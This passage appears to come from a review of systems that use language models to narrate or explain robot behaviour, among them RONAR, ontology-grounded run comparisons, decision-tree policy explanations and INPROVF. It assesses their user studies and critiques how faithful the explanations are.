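| Internal state | Position and movement of each joint and the base, in figures and plain words | "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much" |
| Plan | The task, its steps, the current step and the outcomes of earlier steps | The robot is on its way to the cup |

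An object detector supplies the objects in the first summary, and a language model describes the joint readings in the second. The model then writes the next narration from all three summaries, the earlier narrations from the run and a setting for the kind of narration wanted. The earlier narrations help it avoid repetition but can also cause it to repeat a mistake.

Wang and colleagues say that RONAR needs no engineered templates or symbolic models. This is true of the narration step, but the plan summary depends on a state machine (a fixed sequence of named steps) that the researchers set up for each task.

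The summaries can be wrong before the narration step begins. The published example describes the stool as being to the right of the coffee table and the coffee table as being to the right of the stool. It also describes the camera as both turned to 76 percent of its leftward maximum and "facing mostly straight ahead". RONAR does not check for such contradictions or compare the narration with the summaries.

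The model can also add conclusions that the summaries don't support. One narration includes the statement that the robot has detected no other objects nearby, "ensuring a clear path". But the detector can miss objects, and it covers only what is in front of the camera. In another run, the robot's extended arm hit a chair, but viewers could not tell this from the camera image. A template program would mention a clear path only if someone had written a rule for when a path counts as clear.

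### One control for vocabulary and detail

RONAR's users choose between three modes. Alert mode reports only what needs their attention. Info mode gives a short summary of the surroundings, the robot's state and the plan, without numbers or the names of parts. Debug mode includes every detail, with numbers and technical names.

Switching from info to debug therefore changes both the vocabulary and the amount of detail. CoBot's listeners could set these separately, as abstraction and specificity. A technician who wants only the exact extension of the arm has to read everything else too, and no mode gives a newcomer a full account in everyday language.

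Combining the two is still a reasonable choice, since people mixed up CoBot's separate settings. Choosing among three purposes is also easier than choosing among 36 combinations.

Alert mode also selects events by importance, which CoBot's program could not do. If the robot with the late parcel had recorded its first route as a failed step, alert mode could report the failure and skip the uneventful parts of the trip. But the researchers define no rule for what needs attention and leave the choice to the model each time, so an engineer can't know in advance whether a report will include a particular kind of event.

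None of the modes corresponds to locality, because each narration covers the latest key event. After a run, the model can combine the narrations into a summary of the whole task. In one summary, the robot fails to place the cup in the sink, a person intervenes, and the next attempt succeeds. CoBot's route narration had no template for a failed attempt.

Users still have to choose a mode themselves. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a framework that instead adapts the level of detail to each user, and notes that earlier language-model explainers for robots did not do this.

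### Ratings and failure finding

Wang and colleagues asked 24 people to rate narrations from five methods on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the methods was REFLECT (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), which uses a language model to explain robot failures from a layered summary of the robot's sensor data.

| Method | Naturalness | Informativeness | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, which captions the camera image | 3.25 | 1.69 | 2.56 | 1.81 |
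| REFLECT | 2.13 | 2.94 | 2.88 | 2.81 |
| Raw data given to a vision-language model | 3.38 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 3.75 |
| Raw data given to a language model | 3.94 | 4.06 | 4.25 | 4.13 |
| RONAR | 4.19 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.50 |

RONAR scored highest on every scale, but its overall lead over a language model given raw data was only 0.37 points. The comparison did not include a template program, and none of the four questions covered whether the narration was true. A participant who saw one image and the sentence about a clear path had little chance of noticing that the conclusion was unsupported.

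Ratings of this kind tend to be higher for fuller text. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated one version of a robot's explanations significantly more complete than another, which the researchers attribute to richer and more actionable information. Participants also rated the robot more dependable with that version, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

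RONAR's second test is better evidence because its questions had correct answers. The same 24 people had to say when and why a run had failed, using four different displays. They did best with the display that included narrations. They were similarly accurate with plain video but took much longer. Adding graphs of all the sensor readings to the video did not improve accuracy, so the selection and wording of the information helped, rather than access to more data.

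### Rewording a formal comparison of two runs

RONAR's model chooses what to include and how to word it. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to choose the facts. In its test task, a person and a robot arm inspect a tray of 12 cases for solid-state drives, and the robot passes any case it is unsure about to the person. The system explains how one run differed from another.

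It first calculates three figures for each run: the number of inspections, the total time and the "cost", meaning the number of times the robot was unsure. It stores them using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of categories and relations that lets a program draw conclusions by rule. For example, if one run has a cost of 0 and another has a cost of 3, a rule adds the fact that the first has the lower cost.

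The program also classifies each run as typical or atypical. For each of the three figures, it finds the narrowest range that contains the values from at least 68 percent of the 18 recorded runs, which means 13 runs. A run is typical only if all three of its figures fall within these ranges. The sample limits how much the label means, because all 18 runs involved the same person and the researchers had deliberately varied how easily the robot became unsure.

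An existing algorithm then collects the stored facts about two runs and joins them with "and" or "while". It takes a time interval and one of three levels of specificity, so it keeps two of CoBot's settings. Finally, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI, receives the narrative with instructions to make it shorter and easier to read while keeping its meaning.

In the published example, the narrative shrinks from 132 words to 47. These are some of the changes:

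| Rule-generated narrative | Language model's version |
|---|---|
| "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than and is faster plan than" | "is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than" |
| "'Plan X makespan' has value '28.20'" | "Plan X takes 28.20 time units" |
| "'Plan Y' is classified by 'AtypicalPlan'" | "Plan Y is an atypical plan" |

The new version keeps every fact and is much easier to read. It also keeps the original's misleading phrase "costs 0", which means the robot was never unsure, though a reader will probably take it to be about money or effort. The narrative does not define cost, so the model had no basis for explaining it.

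When the researchers asked for an even shorter version, the model cut the text to 33 words. That version calls Plan X typical but no longer mentions that Plan Y was atypical, which might be the most useful fact for someone investigating why that run took so long.

The researchers repeated the process for all 153 pairs of runs. They measured readability with the Flesch formula, which gives higher scores to texts with shorter words and sentences.

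| Specificity | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

At the highest specificity, a typical listener would have needed about 12 minutes to hear the original and less than one to hear the new version. This is an improvement, since few people would sit through the original. But the rewording also shrinks the difference in length between the two higher levels from over 1,000 words to 27. In a second experiment, after the model shortened its text on request, level 2 averaged 63 words and level 3 averaged 61. Someone who chooses the most detailed setting may therefore hear no more than someone who chooses the middle one, because the model has been told to be brief at both.

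The similarity score is the only measure of correctness, and it is a weak one. It compares how often each word occurs in the two texts:

S = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are lists of word counts that leave out common words such as "and". Two texts score 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Word order has no effect. If the model swapped the names of the two plans throughout its answer, every comparison would be false but the score would stay the same. Paraphrasing correctly would lower the score.

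A better check would be fairly simple. The system stores each fact separately, so a program could look for each figure in the model's text and test whether it belongs to the right plan. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues did not include such a check or test the explanations on users.

The researchers read through the outputs and found one that had gone badly wrong. For one pair of runs, the model wrote 941 words, mostly a list of individual differences, with a readability score of −147, compared with −18 for the original. The model's next-worst text scored 56, so this was a rare failure, but nothing in the system would have stopped it from reaching a listener. They advise anyone who uses the method to inspect its outputs and adjust the instructions.

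### From a policy to a decision path

To explain a policy rather than a particular run, a program first has to extract a rule from it, as Hayes and Shah's did. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Their method has three steps:

1. A program trains a tree to imitate the policy. It also collects states that the tree reaches when it is in control, so that the tree learns what the policy would do there, and trains it again.
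2. For the decision in question, the program follows the tree from the top to the chosen action and lists the tests along the way. This list is the decision path.
3. Templates turn the path into text. A language model receives it with a description of the task and some worked examples, and writes the explanation.

The researchers tried this in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east. If the decision path contains only tests for unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably exploring and ignoring any rubble it has seen. If the path includes a test for rubble, the engineer is probably on its way to clear some.

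Without the path, the model tended to describe what a sensible engineer would do. The researchers compared explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the decision path, from samples of the policy's states and actions, and from the current situation alone. They checked 20 explanations by hand for each combination, and these are some of the shares that were right:

| What the explanation had to identify | Decision path | Samples | Current situation only |
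|---|---|---|---|
| Clears rubble on sight (ambiguous situations) | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explores everything first (ambiguous situations) | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows a fixed route and ignores rubble and victims | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Which room or object an exploring agent is heading for (more than one step away) | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The two rows with scores at or near zero show the main danger of leaving out the rule. People most need explanations when a policy behaves unexpectedly, and in those cases the model gave a plausible but false motive. Including the decision path largely corrected this, although when the exploring agent was more than one step from its destination, most explanations still named the wrong one.

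The path also made invented facts less common. Depending on the situation, they appeared in 0 to 15 percent of explanations based on the path and 12 to 60 percent of those based on the current situation alone.

In a test with 40 people, participants preferred these explanations to a direct transcription of the path and liked them at least as much as explanations by a human expert. Ten other people could also ask the model follow-up questions. They found this helpful when the agent surprised them by exploring first, but not when it cleared rubble on sight.

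A later version of the work, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), tested understanding as well as preference. Twenty-nine people predicted the agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the model's explanations as with none, and 18 times as high as with the transcribed path, which suggests that people predicted less accurately with the transcription than with no explanation. Predictions were about as accurate with the model's explanations as with the expert's, although this time participants preferred the expert's.

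The same study found that people could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts, so developers cannot rely on users to catch false explanations. In interviews, some participants recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the correct one, because it could have been true of a different agent.

An explanation can be unfaithful because the tree differs from the policy, or because the language model misreads the path or adds to it. A developer can measure the first problem by running the tree and the policy on new states and counting disagreements. The second is harder to measure because the model mainly adds a purpose, such as exploring. For the 2025 tests of explanation quality, the researchers used hand-written policies whose intentions they knew. A neural network trained by trial and error may have no such intention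 to compare the explanation with. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that an explanation matches the agent's decision process, but argue that a rough account can still be useful.

### Putting a formal controller into words

Some controllers come with an exact description, so nobody has to infer one from behaviour. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works with controllers that a program derives from a logical specification. These controllers provably complete their tasks as long as stated assumptions about the surroundings hold. Each is a finite automaton, which lists the controller's states and gives the next state for each possible observation.

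In one example, a robot carries a cup between two tables, and the specification assumes that the cup fills or empties only while it is on a table. If the cup empties while the robot is carrying it, the guarantee no longer applies. INPROVF then prompts a language model for new skills, such as a way back to the first table. A formal checker tests whether the robot can complete its task with those skills, and if not, the system sends the model a description of the problem.

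The model first has to turn the automaton into an English description of the robot's behaviour. Meng and colleagues found this "relatively challenging" in preliminary tests because automata are so complex, so they added a worked example to the prompt. It consists of a small automaton, a description of it, and notes on which states each part of the description covers. They instruct the model to write only the description, so its output lacks the notes that would let a person or a program check it piece by piece.

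The descriptions helped the model propose repairs. With them, the system repaired the controller in 35 of 36 runs, compared with 20 of 36 when the model received the automaton without a description. This does not show that the descriptions were accurate. The formal checker examines the new skills, not the text, so a mistake in a description can go unnoticed if the repair works anyway.

For INPROVF, this is an acceptable risk because the checker rejects a bad repair whatever caused it. A co-worker reading the same description to find out when the robot would move would have no such protection. They would also struggle with the wording, because the sample description refers to places and actions by codes such as "t1" and "skill4".

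According to Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, a 2025 system by An and colleagues applies logic earlier, translating the user's question into logical statements so that the explanation stays consistent with the Markov decision process behind the robot's plan. Like Plewnia and Asfour's template system for ARMAR-7, it uses the language model to interpret the question and a formal method to keep the answer accurate.

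### Templates compared with generated text

Zhang and colleagues' participants preferred generated text to templates, but evidence from other robots favours templates. Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, which arranges tasks and conditions in a hierarchy. A program can explain the robot's behaviour by filling templates from the tree or by giving the tree's contents to a language model. LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues compared the two approaches for robot failures in *Templated vs. Generative* (2024). Love, Andriella and Alenyà report in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) that a user study, apparently the 2024 one, found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than the templated ones.

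The two findings are compatible because "template" meant different things. In Zhang and colleagues' studies, the template was a literal transcription of a decision path, which they included as a lower bound on quality. Programs that explain behaviour trees usually have templates written for particular questions, such as why an action failed. A language model can easily improve on a list of conditions but has less to add to a sentence a person wrote for the listener.

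A designer who can foresee the questions may therefore do better with templates. Generated text is more useful when the facts can combine in too many ways to write sentences for in advance, as in a decision path with a dozen conditions.

### Giving the model the robot's data directly

Some systems give the model the robot's logs or camera images instead of a prepared account. This saves a lot of design work, but the answers are less reliable. Scheltinga, in *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, notes that models given robot logs often fail to produce consistently good answers, and tries to improve the models with further training.

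Wang and colleagues measured the difference on failures for which experts had written the correct explanation. RONAR's summaries improved explanation accuracy by 11 percent over giving a language model the raw data, and by 29 percent over giving a vision-language model the same data.

Having a model work directly from images instead of a prepared account reduces accuracy and makes errors harder to trace. RONAR's contradictory positions for the stool and the coffee table are visible because the system wrote them down before the model used them. If a model had made the same mistake while reading an image, an engineer would see only the false sentence and could not tell whether the fault lay in perception or in wording. Lango and Dušek's engineers could trace a wrong word to a line of code, and a prepared account preserves part of that advantage.

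The University of York's *How can LLMs read the room* points out that many measures of faithfulness need a reference text, which does not exist when a robot has just produced a new plan. A rule-generated narrative can also serve as that reference, as in Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues' tests, though an automatic checker would have to compare facts rather than count words.

Preparing the structured account still takes manual work. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes an assistive robot whose language model receives information from the robot's own software modules. The model answered 78 to 100 percent of questions correctly across a varied set of tests, while a vision-language model without that information did considerably worse. In an early trial, the language model took a green apple in the robot's data as evidence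 that a "greenish mug" was also present.

Some of the robot's internal names, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, also caused problems. When the researchers added a dictionary of uncommon terms, accuracy in one experiment rose from 79 to 92 percent.
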